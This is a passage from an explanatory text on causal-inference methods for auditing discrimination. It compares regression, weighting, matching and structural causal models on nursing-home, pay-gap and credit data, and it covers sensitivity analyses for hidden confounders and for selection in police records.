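Robins and colleagues suggested that regression had done well in the original example through luck or "cherry-picking". In their *Rejoinder* (2007), Kang and Schafer answered that they had set the features of the example in advance and expected the doubly robust methods to do better. They agreed that regression had been lucky in one sense, because its predictions were too low in the middle of the range and too high at the extremes, and these errors happened to cancel.

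Tan (2007), in *Comment*, changed one of the distorted variables. The wrong regression now explained 97 percent of the variance in a typical sample, but its root mean squared error rose to 2.67, compared with 1.46 for Tan's doubly robust estimator. AIPW again did very badly, with an error of 441. The regression fitted well where outcomes were observed and extrapolated badly elsewhere. Tan's broader point is that regression extrapolates without warning, whereas with weighting the same lack of data produces large weights, which an auditor can see.

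The propensity model in the original simulation was a logistic regression. Ridgeway and McCaffrey (2007), in *Comment*, replaced it with boosted trees, whose predictions flatten out at the edges of the data, so fewer scores are extreme. This reduced AIPW's error from 51 times that of regression to 0.9 times. They also added an interaction to the true outcome and left it out of the outcome model, the same mistake as in the additive hiring regression. AIPW with boosted scores then had 0.6 times the error of regression.

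Kang and Schafer objected that this gave the analyst a flexible propensity model but no chance to improve the outcome model. Adding a single interaction, which was highly significant in every sample they examined, nearly eliminated the regression's bias. Ridgeway and McCaffrey had anticipated this reply, arguing that an analyst who searches through outcome models can see how each one changes the estimated effect, and may choose the one that gives the answer they prefer. To avoid this, an auditor could specify in advance which interactions with sex to include, or choose them before calculating any gap.

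Other replies proposed new estimators. Tsiatis and Davidian (2007), in *Comment*, suggested using regression alone for people with very small scores and a doubly robust formula for everyone else. Robins and colleagues recommended modelling the difference between the two potential outcomes directly when overlap is poor. *Double-robust and efficient methods for estimating the causal effects* (2020) tests estimators of the average effect in a version of the simulation with no true effect. Its preferred estimator had the smallest bias and error even when both models were wrong. The test was favourable because a model of the difference can always represent a difference of zero, but an auditor can't assume that there is no discrimination.

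Tsiatis and Davidian point out that a simulation can't show which method is best in general, since someone can always construct another simulation in which that method fails. The exchange does show that double robustness offers little protection when propensity scores are close to zero. Robins and colleagues think no single estimate is adequate then, and that an analyst should either stop trying to estimate the outcome for the full population or report how the estimate varies across models.

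### Reading a disagreement between methods

They describe organising such a report by fitting several propensity models and several outcome models, then calculating a doubly robust estimate for every pair. Estimates that share a correct propensity model should agree apart from sampling error, whichever outcome model they use, and the same holds for estimates that share a correct outcome model. In the table of four cases above, both estimates that use experience in the propensity model are −0.15, while the two that ignore it are −0.15 and −0.14, which suggests that the propensity model without experience is wrong.

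A small difference between two estimates may be due to chance. The auditor should bootstrap that difference instead of comparing the estimates' separate intervals, because both estimates come from the same people. The additive and saturated regressions differ by one point, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.7, so the auditor can't tell from these 1,000 records which is right.

If the difference is too large to be due to chance, Kang and Schafer recommend plotting the outcome model's errors against the propensity score. For the invented women, the additive model's error is −0.048 at a score of 0.2 and +0.016 at 0.6. A trend like this shows that the model's errors are related to group membership, and such errors bias the estimated effect.

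| Pattern | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Regression and weighting disagree, and the weighted groups still have different covariates | Wrong propensity model | Add missing covariates or interactions and check balance again |
| Regression and weighting disagree, but the groups are balanced and no weight is extreme | Wrong outcome model | Compare predictions with outcomes in each cell, and plot errors against the propensity score |
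| AIPW is far from both regression and weighting | A few large weights multiplying prediction errors | List the largest weights, normalise them, and refit the scores with a more flexible model |
| With one propensity model, AIPW changes whenever the outcome model does | That propensity model is wrong, and so is at least one outcome model | Check balance on squares and interactions |
| A machine-learning estimate changes a lot after cross-fitting | Overfitting | Compare predictions with outcomes for people left out of the fitting |
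| The SCM's total effect differs from the adjusted regression but matches a regression without the mediators | Different estimands | Return to the written statement of what the audit holds fixed |
| The SCM's direct effect is the same in either order | No interaction between the attribute and the mediators, or an equation that leaves it out | Add the interaction and split the effect again |
| Every method agrees | Adequate models, the same calculation in different forms, or an omission they all share | Confirm that the methods could have disagreed, then look for causes missing from the file |

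## Comparisons of the estimators on real and simulated data

In the simulated hiring data, we know the correct effects, so we can tell which estimate is wrong. We can't check this with real records. When two estimators disagree, one of the models may be wrong, or the estimators may be averaging over different people.

### Nursing-home residents in the Basque Country

Amnesty International Spain has argued that nursing-home residents suffered discrimination during the COVID-19 pandemic. *A study on group fairness in healthcare outcomes for nursing home residents* (Inouzhe, Barrio and colleagues, 2023) examines this claim for the Basque Country, treating residence in a nursing home as the protected attribute. The data cover 8,032 residents and 77,779 other people, all aged 60 or over, who tested positive between March 2020 and January 2022. The outcomes are admission to hospital for COVID-19,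 death within about three months, and death in hospital. The covariates include age, sex, dementia, heart failure, other illnesses and the number of prescribed treatments.

The researchers split the data into four periods and used eight estimators. One is the raw difference between the groups. Another is outcome regression, with boosted trees for admissions and overall deaths and random forests for deaths in hospital. Two use inverse propensity weights, and one of these is doubly robust. The other four use matching, which compares residents with non-residents who have similar covariates or propensity scores. The estimated effects of living in a nursing home on the chance of admission, in percentage points, are as follows:

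| Estimator | Mar–Jun 2020 | Jul–Dec 2020 | Jan–mid-Dec 2021 | Mid-Dec 2021–Jan 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | −37 | −1 | 0 | +5 |
| Outcome regression | −35.4 | −5.9 | −6.9 | +5.2 |
| Weighting (two versions) | −31 and −36 | −4 and −4 | −4 and −6 | +4 and +4 |
| Matching (four versions) | −48 to −43 | −15 to −14 | −15 to −13 | −5 to −3 |

All eight estimators give a very large effect in the first wave. For the second and third periods, Inouzhe and colleagues report that weighting gives no evidence of unfairness, regression gives a smaller effect and matching gives a strong one.

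"No evidence" here means that a 95 percent interval includes zero. In the second period, both weighting intervals run from −9 to +1. They include the regression estimate of −5.9, so the regression and weighting results are compatible. The matching intervals all lie between −18 and −11, so matching disagrees with both. In the third period, one of the two weighting intervals runs from −11 to −1 and excludes zero, contrary to the researchers' summary. It is unclear whether this is the doubly robust version, because the researchers label the two versions one way in their overview of the estimators and the opposite way in their formulas.

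The regression intervals are far too narrow. In the second period, the interval runs from −6.0 to −5.8, although the admission rate of the 2,314 residents alone has a standard error of about 0.8 points. The calculation probably leaves out the uncertainty from fitting the model.

The estimators agree more closely on deaths. In the second period, residents were 31 percentage points more likely to die than non-residents. Regression reduces this difference to 14.7 points, weighting to 14 and 15, and matching to between 12 and 14. Deaths in hospital are harder to estimate because the sample is smaller. In the third period, one weighting estimate is 27 points, with an interval from 1 to 53.

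A lower admission rate doesn't necessarily mean worse care. Until the end of 2021, the Basque health service treated some residents in nursing homes equipped for the purpose, and Inouzhe and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly explain the results.

### Whether the methods describe different people

Inouzhe and colleagues suggest that weighting relies mainly on residents who resemble the younger and healthier non-residents, while matching selects non-residents who resemble the residents. In other words, regression and weighting estimate the effect for everyone in the file, and matching estimates it for the residents. All the estimates could be right if living in a nursing home made more difference to frail people.

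The effect could be −15 points for residents and −4 points on average across the whole sample. Residents made up 10.8 percent of the sample in the second period, so the effect for non-residents would then be about −2.7 points.

The researchers could test this explanation with the regression they have already fitted. Averaging its predictions over the residents alone would estimate the effect for residents, just as the invented employer's effect was 12.5 points for the women and 15 for all applicants. A result near −15 would mean that the different populations explain the disagreement, while a result near −6 would suggest a problem with one of the methods. The published results don't include this average.

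The first period offers some indirect evidence. Two versions of matching could leave out 60 to 75 percent of the residents, keeping those who most resembled non-residents. If frail residents were affected more, leaving them out should shrink the effect. For admissions, the effect shrank only from −48 and −47 points to −43 and −44. For deaths, it roughly halved, from 18 and 19 points to 9, close to the regression and weighting estimates.

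But leaving people out also made the groups more comparable. One measure of the distance between the groups' covariates was 0.19 before matching, 0.14 after matching all residents, and 0.05 to 0.06 after dropping those hardest to match. The fall in the estimated effect on deaths may therefore come from better balance.

The gap between the estimates in the last period, when regression gives +5.2 percentage points and matching gives −5 to −3, is harder to explain by the different populations they describe. Residents were only 3.9 percent of the sample, so the regression estimate describes non-residents almost entirely. About 5.8 percent of non-residents went to hospital, and the estimate implies that nearly twice as many would have gone if they had lived in nursing homes. The matching estimates imply that actual residents would have gone to hospital more often if they had lived elsewhere.

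Such a reversal is possible, but extrapolation seems at least as likely an explanation. The regression used data on 919 residents to predict what would happen to 22,406 non-residents, and 39 percent of the residents had dementia, compared with 3 percent of the non-residents.

### Covariates recorded at admission

Two of the covariates depend on the date of hospitalisation. One is the number of days from the first positive test in the period to the person's admission, and the other is the number of days from the person's own positive test to admission. Inouzhe and colleagues use them as proxies for the pressure on the health system and the severity of the illness.

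Someone who never went to hospital has no admission date, and the researchers don't explain what value they used instead. If the auditor of the invented employer adjusted for the date of the job offer, which only successful applicants have, men and women with the same value would always have the same outcome, and the estimated effect would be zero. The large effects in the first wave suggest that the Basque covariates did not reveal the outcome so completely. They could still have distorted the estimates for admissions, by different amounts for different methods. A boosted tree can easily isolate a placeholder value, whereas a distance measure combines it with the other 13 covariates.

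For deaths, these covariates may be mediators. If residents reached hospital later and some died because of the delay, adjusting for the delay removes those deaths from the estimated effect. This matters most for deaths in hospital, because when matching on covariates for that outcome, the researchers gave the delay four to eight times the standard weight in three of the four periods, after trying several sets of weights to improve balance.

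The delay probably reflects both how ill people were and how others treated them, which raises a difficulty similar to the one with Harvard's personal rating. Comparing estimates with and without the two covariates would show how much the estimates depend on them.

### Counting estimators

Inouzhe and colleagues consider the evidence of unfairness robust if a clear majority of the estimators have intervals that exclude zero. For admissions in the second period, five of the eight estimators meet this condition, but four of those five are versions of matching. Counting each type of method once gives a tie, because the intervals for regression and matching exclude zero and those for weighting and the raw difference include it. The raw difference shouldn't count, though, because it doesn't adjust for anything.

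Five of the eight intervals also exclude zero in the last period, two above it and three below. The researchers sensibly don't treat this as a majority for unfairness.

More fundamentally, a vote among the estimators can't determine which population an audit is about. If residents complain that hospitals turned them away, the effect on residents is the relevant one, even if several estimators of the average effect on everyone give a different answer. Agreement between the estimators wouldn't reveal an unmeasured cause either, a problem the researchers examine separately with sensitivity plots.

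### Gender pay gaps in Switzerland and Poland

Pay studies have compared methods more systematically. Strittmatter and Wunsch used their Swiss pay data to vary three choices: whether to require comparable men and women, how flexibly to model the determinants of wages, and which estimator to use. These choices reduced the unexplained gap by as much as 50 percent, even when the wage determinants stayed the same. Strittmatter and Wunsch conclude that the method matters at least as much as the choice of determinants, and criticise most earlier studies for using needlessly restrictive linear models.

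The reduction may partly come from a change in population, because requiring comparability can exclude the many Swiss women who have no comparable man.

In Poland, requiring comparability had the opposite effect. Goraus, Tyrowicz and van der Velde (2017), in *Which gender wage gap estimates to trust?*, applied a range of parametric and non-parametric methods to labour force data from 2012. The raw gap was nearly 10 percent of women's wages, and the adjusted gaps were 15 to 23 percent. Adjustment increased the gap because employed women had characteristics that normally bring higher pay. Methods that accounted for a lack of comparable people and for selection into employment gave larger gaps than those that did not.

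Changing the covariates within a single method moved the estimate by at most 3 points. Since the full range is 8 points, at least two methods must have differed by at least 5 points with the same covariates. Some of that difference could again come from the people each method leaves out.

GRAPE, the researchers' group, writes in *Nie ufaj prostym intuicjom* that after examining more than 2,500 estimates, they no longer worry much about selection into employment. They care more about avoiding comparisons between people who are too different, which they call "cows and horses". They prefer quantile methods, which examine gaps across the wage distribution, or Hugo Ñopo's decomposition, which matches men and women exactly and accounts separately for those without a match.

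In *Gender wage gaps around EU and across methods*, GRAPE reports estimates by many methods for EU countries and warns that the same method may overstate inequality in one labour market and understate it in another, which makes international rankings difficult. Goraus Tanska, Tyrowicz and van der Velde (2020), in *How rankings disguise gender inequality*, argue that researchers need to assess features such as gendered selection into employment before they can adjust adequately. An auditor comparing a company's offices in several countries would face the same problem.

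More recent Polish figures depend less on the estimator. Rozszczypala (2025) reports an average raw gap of 7 percent and adjusted gaps of 18 to 21 percent, whatever the method. The covariates always include age and education, and some versions add experience, industry, firm size and type of contract. Only adding occupation makes a large difference, reducing the adjusted gap to about 12 to 17 percent.

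Goraus and colleagues found that adding covariates almost always increased the gap, so this result is an exception. Occupation is also a mediator, so someone auditing pay within each job would adjust for it, but someone auditing promotion would not.

### A simulation with intersecting groups

Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction*, compared regression and weighting on simulated patients. As in the lending example, the treatment is a decision and not the protected attribute. Let Y⁰ = 1 if a patient would have a bad outcome without treatment, and let S = 1 if a model flags the patient as high risk. The counterfactual false negative rate in group a is

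P(S = 0 | Y⁰ = 1, A = a),

the share of patients the model misses among those who would do badly if untreated. Nobody observes Y⁰ for treated patients, so it has to be estimated. Wastvedt and colleagues then average the absolute differences in this rate between all pairs of groups.

Their simulation has two protected characteristics and therefore four groups, which range from 6 to 58 percent of the population. They generated 500 datasets at each of four sizes, from 1,000 to 9,000 people. They estimated the rates by outcome regression and by weighting with three kinds of propensity score: those from a simple parametric model, those from a combination of that model and a random forest, and the true scores.

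When the model treated several groups differently, all four estimators were approximately correct at every sample size. Regression was slightly more precise. When there was little unfairness, all four overestimated it in small samples, though the error shrank as the samples grew.

The overestimate arises because positive and negative errors can't cancel once differences are made absolute. If two groups each have a true rate of 30 percent and the auditor estimates each rate from 50 people, the absolute difference will average about 7 percentage points by chance. To account for this, Wastvedt and colleagues shuffle the group labels many times, which gives the differences to expect from a perfectly fair model.

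Regression had an advantage because the researchers knew the true outcome equation and could specify it correctly, which an auditor can rarely do. In another test, they gave the propensity model distorted covariates like those in Kang and Schafer's simulation. This biased the error rates for individual groups, but the biases happened to cancel in the average difference, so an auditor who checked only the average would have missed them.

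Wastvedt and colleagues prefer weighting for clinical audits because hospitals usually know more about how doctors choose treatments than about what determines patients' outcomes. The reverse may be true in a hiring audit, because nobody assigns applicants a sex but the employer may have written down its selection criteria.

They also used weighting to audit a COVID-19 risk model on 3,519 patients, divided into six groups by age and race. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, the average and maximum differences indicated unfairness, but the variance of the differences did not. Most of the disparity was between age groups. The sample had too few younger Black patients to calculate an interval for their false negative rate.

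*FairLogue* (2026), a toolkit for similar audits of clinical models, includes a case study in which the counterfactual measures are close to zero after adjustment for covariates. Its developers advise reading such results alongside the unadjusted disparities.

### Structural causal models and the other methods

COMPAS, Adult and German Credit are the standard datasets in fairness research, but few published studies seem to use a structural causal model (SCM), outcome regression and weighting to estimate the same effect on any of them. The available comparisons usually change something besides the estimator.

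Khademi and colleagues used matching to analyze police stops and found no significant effect of race on arrests, while an earlier SCM-based study by Kusner and colleagues had found racial bias. Khademi and colleagues suggest that a process can be fair on average and still unfair to individuals. But they used only about a sixth of the stops recorded in 2014 and held all their covariates fixed, which an SCM normally doesn't do. The sample and the estimand could both explain the conflict.

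On Adult, we can't directly compare Khademi and colleagues' odds ratios with the effects from SCM software described earlier, because the scales and covariates differ.

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) models recidivism scores like those from COMPAS using an SCM in which birthplace is a confounder and previous crimes are a mediator. Partial identification gives a range of effects compatible with the data and assumptions. A single regression estimate could fall inside that range and still be incorrect.

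Shah, Shanmugam and Kocaoglu (2023), in *Front-door Adjustment Beyond Markov Equivalence with Limited Graph Knowledge*, estimated the effect of age, divided at 25, on credit risk in the German Credit data. They assumed that age and credit risk share an unmeasured cause, which rules out the usual adjustment. Front-door adjustment instead combines the effect of age on intermediate variables with the effect of those variables on credit risk. Their version requires a list of the variables that age directly affects, but not the whole causal graph. Its two formulas should give the same answer if its conditions hold.

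| Assumed direct effects of age | First formula (points) | Second formula (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Dependants, savings and job | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| Dependants and savings | 0.84 | −0.46 |

Shah and colleagues conclude from the opposite signs in the second row that age probably does affect a person's job directly. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because all four estimates are close to zero. The reported margins of 0.08 to 0.21 points come from repeatedly splitting the same 1,000 applicants, so they probably understate the uncertainty. On the Adult dataset, the procedure found no set of variables that met its conditions.

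Wu, Wang and Li (2025) give a fuller comparison in *The Causal Round Trip*, a paper from outside fairness research. They built an SCM with a diffusion model, the kind of neural network often used to generate images. They tested it on simulated data designed to make propensity methods fail and on a well-known job-training dataset with a benchmark from a randomised trial. The table gives the average and standard deviation of about five runs of each method, including causal forest, which estimates effects with many decision trees.

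| Method | Simulated data (true effect 5,000) | Job training (benchmark about $1,794) |
|---|---|---|
| SCM | 5,267 ± 197 | $1,567 ± 202 |
| Linear regression | 5,349 ± 23 | $46 ± 77 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 5,386 ± 52 | −$123 ± 51 |
| Causal forest | 4,896 ± 69 | $1,085 ± 786 |

In the simulated data, the SCM, linear regression and weighting all overestimate the effect by 5 to 8 percent. In the job-training data, only the SCM comes close to the benchmark. The SCM's graph for these data contains only confounders, so all the methods should be estimating the same effect. The SCM's advantage therefore probably comes from its flexible outcome equation, and an equally flexible regression might have done as well. Kline's separate linear regression came close to the randomised result on data from the same programme, although the comparison group may have been different.

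Wu and colleagues also tested an SCM based on a normalising flow, which is a neural network with an exact inverse. It reproduced the data well, but its error score for individual effects was about 442,000, compared with 1,072 for their own model. They explain that many sets of equations fit the same data, and training for fit alone does not favour the causal ones.

### How far the results moved

The changes below, in percentage points, give some idea of how much each choice mattered in the Basque and Polish studies. For the Basque data, the covariates column compares no adjustment with full adjustment, and the population column compares everyone with the residents.

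| Data | Estimator | Covariates | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque admissions, Jul–Dec 2020 | 2 | 3 to 5 | 8 to 11 |
| Basque deaths, Jul–Dec 2020 | about 1 | 16 to 17 | 0 to 3 |
| Polish pay, 2012 | at least 5 | at most 3 | not separated |
| Polish pay, 2025 report | at most 3 | 4 to 6, from adding occupation | not separated |

In the Basque data, regression and weighting differ little when they use the same covariates and average over the same people. Covariates matter most for deaths, because residents were older and sicker. The largest change for admissions comes from averaging over the residents only, but that change also includes the effect of switching to matching.

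The 2012 Polish study is the clearest case in this table where the choice of method mattered more than the choice of covariates. The job-training data are a more extreme case, since the SCM and weighting estimates differ by about $1,700 when they should measure the same effect. So even if regression and weighting agree closely in one dataset, it is still worth comparing them in another.

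## Unmeasured causes and selected data

Suppose the invented employer pays no attention to sex. It hires on experience and on a professional licence, which appears on every CV but not in the auditor's file. At high experience, it hires 65 percent of applicants with the licence and 35 percent of those without. At low experience, it hires 45 and 15 percent. More of the men hold the licence, which gives these rates:

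| Experience | Men with licence | Women with licence | Men hired | Women hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5/6 | 1/6 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Low | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The hiring rates are the same as in the original table, but the correct effect of perceived sex is now zero. Outcome regression, propensity weighting and a structural causal model (SCM) in which experience precedes sex all estimate −0.15. A doubly robust estimator also gives −0.15, because it protects against a badly fitted model but not against an unmeasured cause.

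### What agreement between methods shows

*FairLogue*, the toolkit for auditing clinical models, offers one estimator that uses only an outcome model and another that adds a propensity model. It recommends running both and states that agreement suggests "stable" and well-identified estimates. Running both is reasonable, but agreement doesn't show that an effect is identified. An effect is identified only if the assumptions are true and unlimited records would determine it under them. Both estimators use the same covariates and assume unconfoundedness, so they would agree on the wrong answer for the employer above. *FairLogue* acknowledges elsewhere that omitted confounders can distort the results of either version. Its case study, on glaucoma surgery, reports only the outcome-model version.

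*Sense and Sensitivity Analysis* (Veitch and Zaveri, 2020) separates estimating the adjusted difference from judging how far it is from the causal effect. Agreement between methods that could have disagreed helps only with the estimate. It makes a badly fitted model a less likely explanation for the gap, but the gap could still come from discrimination, chance or anything the methods have in common.

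### How large an omission would have to be

Suppose the hidden cause raises everyone's chance of a job by the same amount, δ. Then

estimated effect = correct effect + δ × D,

where D is the share of women with the hidden cause minus the share of men, compared at equal experience and averaged over all applicants. The licence has δ = 0.30. It is 67 points less common among women at high experience and 33 points less common at low, so D = −0.50. The bias is 0.30 × −0.50 = −0.15, which is the whole gap. Averaged over the women's mix of experience, D is −0.417 and the bias is −0.125, so the licence also accounts for the whole effect among women.

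*Quantitative bias analysis for unmeasured confounding in unanchored population-adjusted indirect comparisons* gives the version for linear regression and credits it to Cinelli and Hazlett (2020). The additive regression averages D with overlap weights, so the average is −0.467 and the bias is −0.14, which accounts for that regression's entire sex coefficient.

The bias from omitting a cause is its effect on hiring multiplied by the difference in how common it is among men and women. To explain the 15-point gap, a cause that raises hiring by 20 points would have to be 75 points more common among men, and one that raises it by 60 points would have to be 25 points more common. An employer who objects that the audit omitted a cause should therefore show how much that cause affects hiring and how much more common it is among men. An omission can also make the estimate too small. If the licence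 were more common among women, the correct effect would be larger than 15 points.

An audit of sex from birth is less exposed to this problem. If sex affects who gets a licence, the licence is another mediator, and the total effect of −0.25 is still correct, but its division into direct and indirect parts is wrong.

Readers can make a rough check without the original data. Zhang and Small (2026), in *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies*, take the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect and ask whether hidden causes could produce a difference that large. The interval for the invented employer runs from about 8 to 22 points, so hidden causes would need to produce a difference of about 8 points. A licence that raised the outcome rate by 30 points would do this if it were only about 28 points more common among men.

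Zhang and Small apply the check to well-known medical studies, including these:

| Study | Estimate | End nearest to no effect | What later evidence showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caffeine in pregnancy and low birth weight | 2.3 times the risk | 1.1 times | A trial of decaffeinated coffee found no effect |
| Smoking and lung cancer deaths | 9.17 times the rate | 5.04 times | Smoking causes lung cancer |
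| Vitamin C and survival with terminal cancer | 160 more days | 100 more days | Trials found no effect |

The vitamin C study did not adjust for the stage of the disease, although its result looked about as secure as the smoking one. Doctors appear to have judged the vitamin C patients terminal much earlier in their illness. A large effect is therefore reassuring only if the study has adjusted for the main causes of the outcome. A hiring audit with no data on qualifications has much the same problem.

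### Comparing hidden causes with measured ones

It is hard to judge in the abstract whether a 15-point bias is plausible, so auditors often use a measured covariate as a benchmark. In the invented audit, leaving out experience changes the estimate from −0.15 to −0.25, a bias of 10 points. If a hidden cause produced as much bias as that, the remaining effect would be 5 points and the confidence interval would include zero. To explain the whole gap, a hidden cause would have to produce one and a half times as much bias as experience does.

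Zhang and Small show how to do something similar with a published regression table. In one study, women who had lost a brother or sister while growing up had 0.52 fewer years of education. The study didn't record whether the sibling who died had been disabled. Having a mother who gave birth as a teenager was associated with 0.23 fewer years. If the sibling's disability mattered no more than having a teenage mother, it couldn't account for the full 0.52. Sampling error makes this result less clear, because the two confidence intervals overlap. The invented employer's results fail this check because the additive regression's coefficient for experience, 0.264, is larger in magnitude than its coefficient for sex, −0.14.

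*Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) warns that these benchmarks can't rule out confounding, since a hidden cause could be stronger than every measured one. They can also misjudge a hidden cause that is only as strong as a measured one. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) includes a simulation with a hidden covariate identical to a measured one. The usual benchmark compares predictions with and without the measured covariate, and the hidden one is missing both times. This benchmark underestimated the hidden covariate's strength, even though the analyst correctly judged the two equally important. The paper used a formal correction in its analysis of policing in New York.

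### Austen plots

Veitch and Zaveri's Austen plots put benchmarks on a graph. The horizontal axis measures how much a hidden cause would improve predictions of group membership:

α = 1 − E[e(X,U)(1 − e(X,U))] / E[e(X)(1 − e(X))].

Here e(X) is the usual propensity score, and e(X,U) is the score if we also knew the hidden cause U. The vertical axis is the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that U would explain. The curve shows every combination of the two axis values that would produce a chosen amount of bias, and the dots show the measured covariates.

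We can calculate where experience would lie for the invented employer. Without experience, everyone's score is 0.4 and e(1 − e) is 0.24. With experience, e(1 − e) averages 0.20, so α is 1 − 0.20/0.24 = 0.17. Adding experience to a model with sex alone reduces the mean squared error from 0.225 to 0.210, which is 7 percent of the remaining variation. By Veitch and Zaveri's formulas, a hidden cause with the same α would have to explain about 13 percent to produce a 15-point bias, but only 4 percent to produce the 8-point bias that would bring the interval to zero. Experience therefore lies below the 15-point curve and above the 8-point curve.

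The method needs only predictions of the outcome and of group membership, so it works with regressions, boosted trees or any other predictive model. But it assumes a particular distribution for the hidden cause's influence. Veitch and Zaveri recommend grouping related covariates because, if a file has three measures of experience, removing any one of them changes little, so each looks unimportant.

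Inouzhe and colleagues used Austen plots in their study of Basque nursing homes. For hospital admissions in 2021, they examined how strong a hidden cause would have to be to make half their estimators' intervals include zero. A hidden cause that predicted who lived in a nursing home as well as age and all the recorded illnesses combined would also have to affect admission as much as those factors combined. The researchers regard that as quite a strong effect. But they had no measure of frailty or of whether people could look after themselves, which are common reasons for moving into a nursing home, so a hidden cause that strong doesn't seem far-fetched.

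### Bounds instead of a single estimate

An auditor can also assume a limit on hidden confounding and report the range of effects consistent with it. For the women in the invented data, adjusting for experience gives an estimated hiring rate of 0.375 if the employer had treated them as men. If hidden causes could make that estimate wrong by a factor of up to γ in either direction, the correct rate is between 0.375/γ and 0.375γ. The women's actual rate was 0.25, so the data show a disadvantage for them as long as γ is below 1.5.

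*Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Byun, Sam and colleagues, 2024) uses bounds to compare rates of treatment with Paxlovid, a COVID-19 drug, by race among high-risk US outpatients who would have died without treatment. Nobody knows which of the treated patients would have died without the drug, but records from before it was available show how often similar patients died.

Their method can give useful bounds without assuming any limit on confounding if the outcome is common enough. Suppose 90 of 100 patients would die untreated and doctors treat 50 of the 100. At most 10 of the treated patients would have survived anyway, so doctors treated between 40 and 50 of the 90 who would have died, or 44 to 56 percent. But few of the COVID-19 outpatients died, and more of them received Paxlovid than would have died without it, so the bounds were too wide to be useful.

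Byun and colleagues then assumed that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the chance of treatment differed by a factor of at most γ between those who would die untreated and those who would survive. Under this assumption, Black patients who would have died untreated were less likely to get the drug than comparable White patients for γ up to 1.11, and less likely than comparable Asian patients for γ up to 1.21. As a benchmark, having diabetes changed a patient's predicted chance of treatment by a factor of at most 1.09.

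They conclude that only a hidden cause more influential than diabetes could explain the disparities. That is correct for a single cause, but the margin between 1.09 and 1.11 is small, and two modest hidden causes together could exceed it. The comparison with Asian patients is more robust to hidden causes.

### When the graph decides the answer

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* starts from a causal graph with hidden common causes, samples many SCMs that fit both the graph and the data, and reports the middle 95 percent of the effects they imply. Applied to COMPAS, this method put the direct effect of being over 30 on the chance of a high-risk score between −23.5 and +0.1 percentage points. The range is wide because the data are compatible with very different hidden causes.

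The range for race is much narrower. The spurious effect, which comes from shared causes of race and the score, was between 23.5 and 27.7 points. The graph contains no causal path from race to the score, so the direct and indirect effects are zero by assumption, and the spurious effect must equal the raw gap of 25.4 points. The narrow range is not evidence that COMPAS treats Black and other defendants alike, because the researchers assumed this when they chose the graph.

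Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, have the opposite difficulty with the German Credit data. They calculate a "causal harm rate", the share of applicants whose predicted decision would change if their sex changed along forbidden causal paths. When the model included a direct path from sex to the decision, the rate was 20.4 percent. They then refitted the model with a hidden confounder of increasing strength, and the rate's lower confidence limit never fell below 17.2 percent.

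The result is stable for the confounders tested, but the paper doesn't compare the strongest of these with any measured covariate. The direct path in the graph is also an assumption. In a test on synthetic data with known discrimination, leaving that path out reduced the harm rate from 43.0 to 1.2 percent, so the choice of graph mattered far more than the hidden confounder.

Kareem and Çeliktaş also argue that ordinary measures understate the harm, because the gap between men's and women's approval rates was only 8.7 points. That gap isn't directly comparable to the harm rate, which counts changes in both directions. If changing sex helped 10 percent of applicants and hurt another 10 percent, the harm rate would be 20 percent and the average effect zero.

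### Hidden causes between mediators

Hidden causes can link any of the equations in an SCM. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) represents such a cause as a correlation between the equations' noise terms. In its first example, race affects law school applicants' college grades and admission test scores, and grades also affect test scores. An unrecorded trait, such as family support, could raise both grades and test scores, but the standard model treats their noise terms as independent.

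Their test has four steps:

1. Fit the standard model and train a predictor that is counterfactually fair under it, meaning that its prediction for a person would not change with their race.
2. Choose a correlation for the noise terms, and refit the equations.
3. Use the refitted equations to work out each person's grades and test score if their race were different.
4. Run the predictor on the new values. The average squared change in its predictions is the unfairness that the hidden cause would produce.

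The auditor repeats this for a range of correlations and asks experts which are plausible. With three or more linked variables, there are too many combinations to try them all, so an algorithm searches for the worst one within a set limit. Kilbertus and colleagues did this with a survey of staff in the UK's National Health Service, predicting health from satisfaction with the job, the manager and the organisation.

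In both datasets, unfairness rose quickly as the correlation moved away from zero, then stayed fairly level and rose again near the end of the range. The level part is the most informative, because the researchers suspect that misspecified equations caused the first rise in the law school data and numerical problems caused the last.

In a purely linear model without shrinkage, an unmeasured common cause of grades and test scores biases the estimated direct effect of race on test scores and the estimated effect through grades, but the two errors cancel in the total effect. The unfairness Kilbertus and colleagues measured must therefore come from nonlinear terms or shrinkage. The errors remain when an auditor reports the direct and indirect effects separately.

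Kilbertus and colleagues also found that ordinary predictors were less fair than theirs at every level of confounding. This comparison favours their method, because they measured an ordinary predictor's unfairness by how far its predictions were from their own predictor's.

### Discrimination before the records begin

Records can also mislead because they leave people out. Police files, for example, omit people whom officers saw but did not stop. *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) shows that if officers discriminate in choosing whom to stop, the usual estimates of discrimination after the stop are biased, even for the people who were stopped.

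Suppose officers see 1,000 Black and 1,000 white civilians. In each group, 100 people behave very suspiciously and 900 slightly so. Officers stop everyone who is very suspicious, but they stop three times as many Black as white people from the other group. They are also readier to use force against Black people:

| | Black people stopped | Force used | White people stopped | Force used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
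| Very suspicious | 100 | 36 (36%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Slightly suspicious | 300 | 24 (8%) | 100 | 5 (5%) |
| All stops | 400 | 60 (15%) | 200 | 35 (17.5%) |

If the records omit how suspiciously people behaved, officers appear to use force less often against Black people, because the extra stops add many Black people whose behaviour rarely leads to force. Hiring records can be biased in the same way. If an agency forwards women's applications only when they are exceptionally strong, the women in the employer's records will have more unrecorded strengths than the men, and the employer's discrimination will look smaller than it is.

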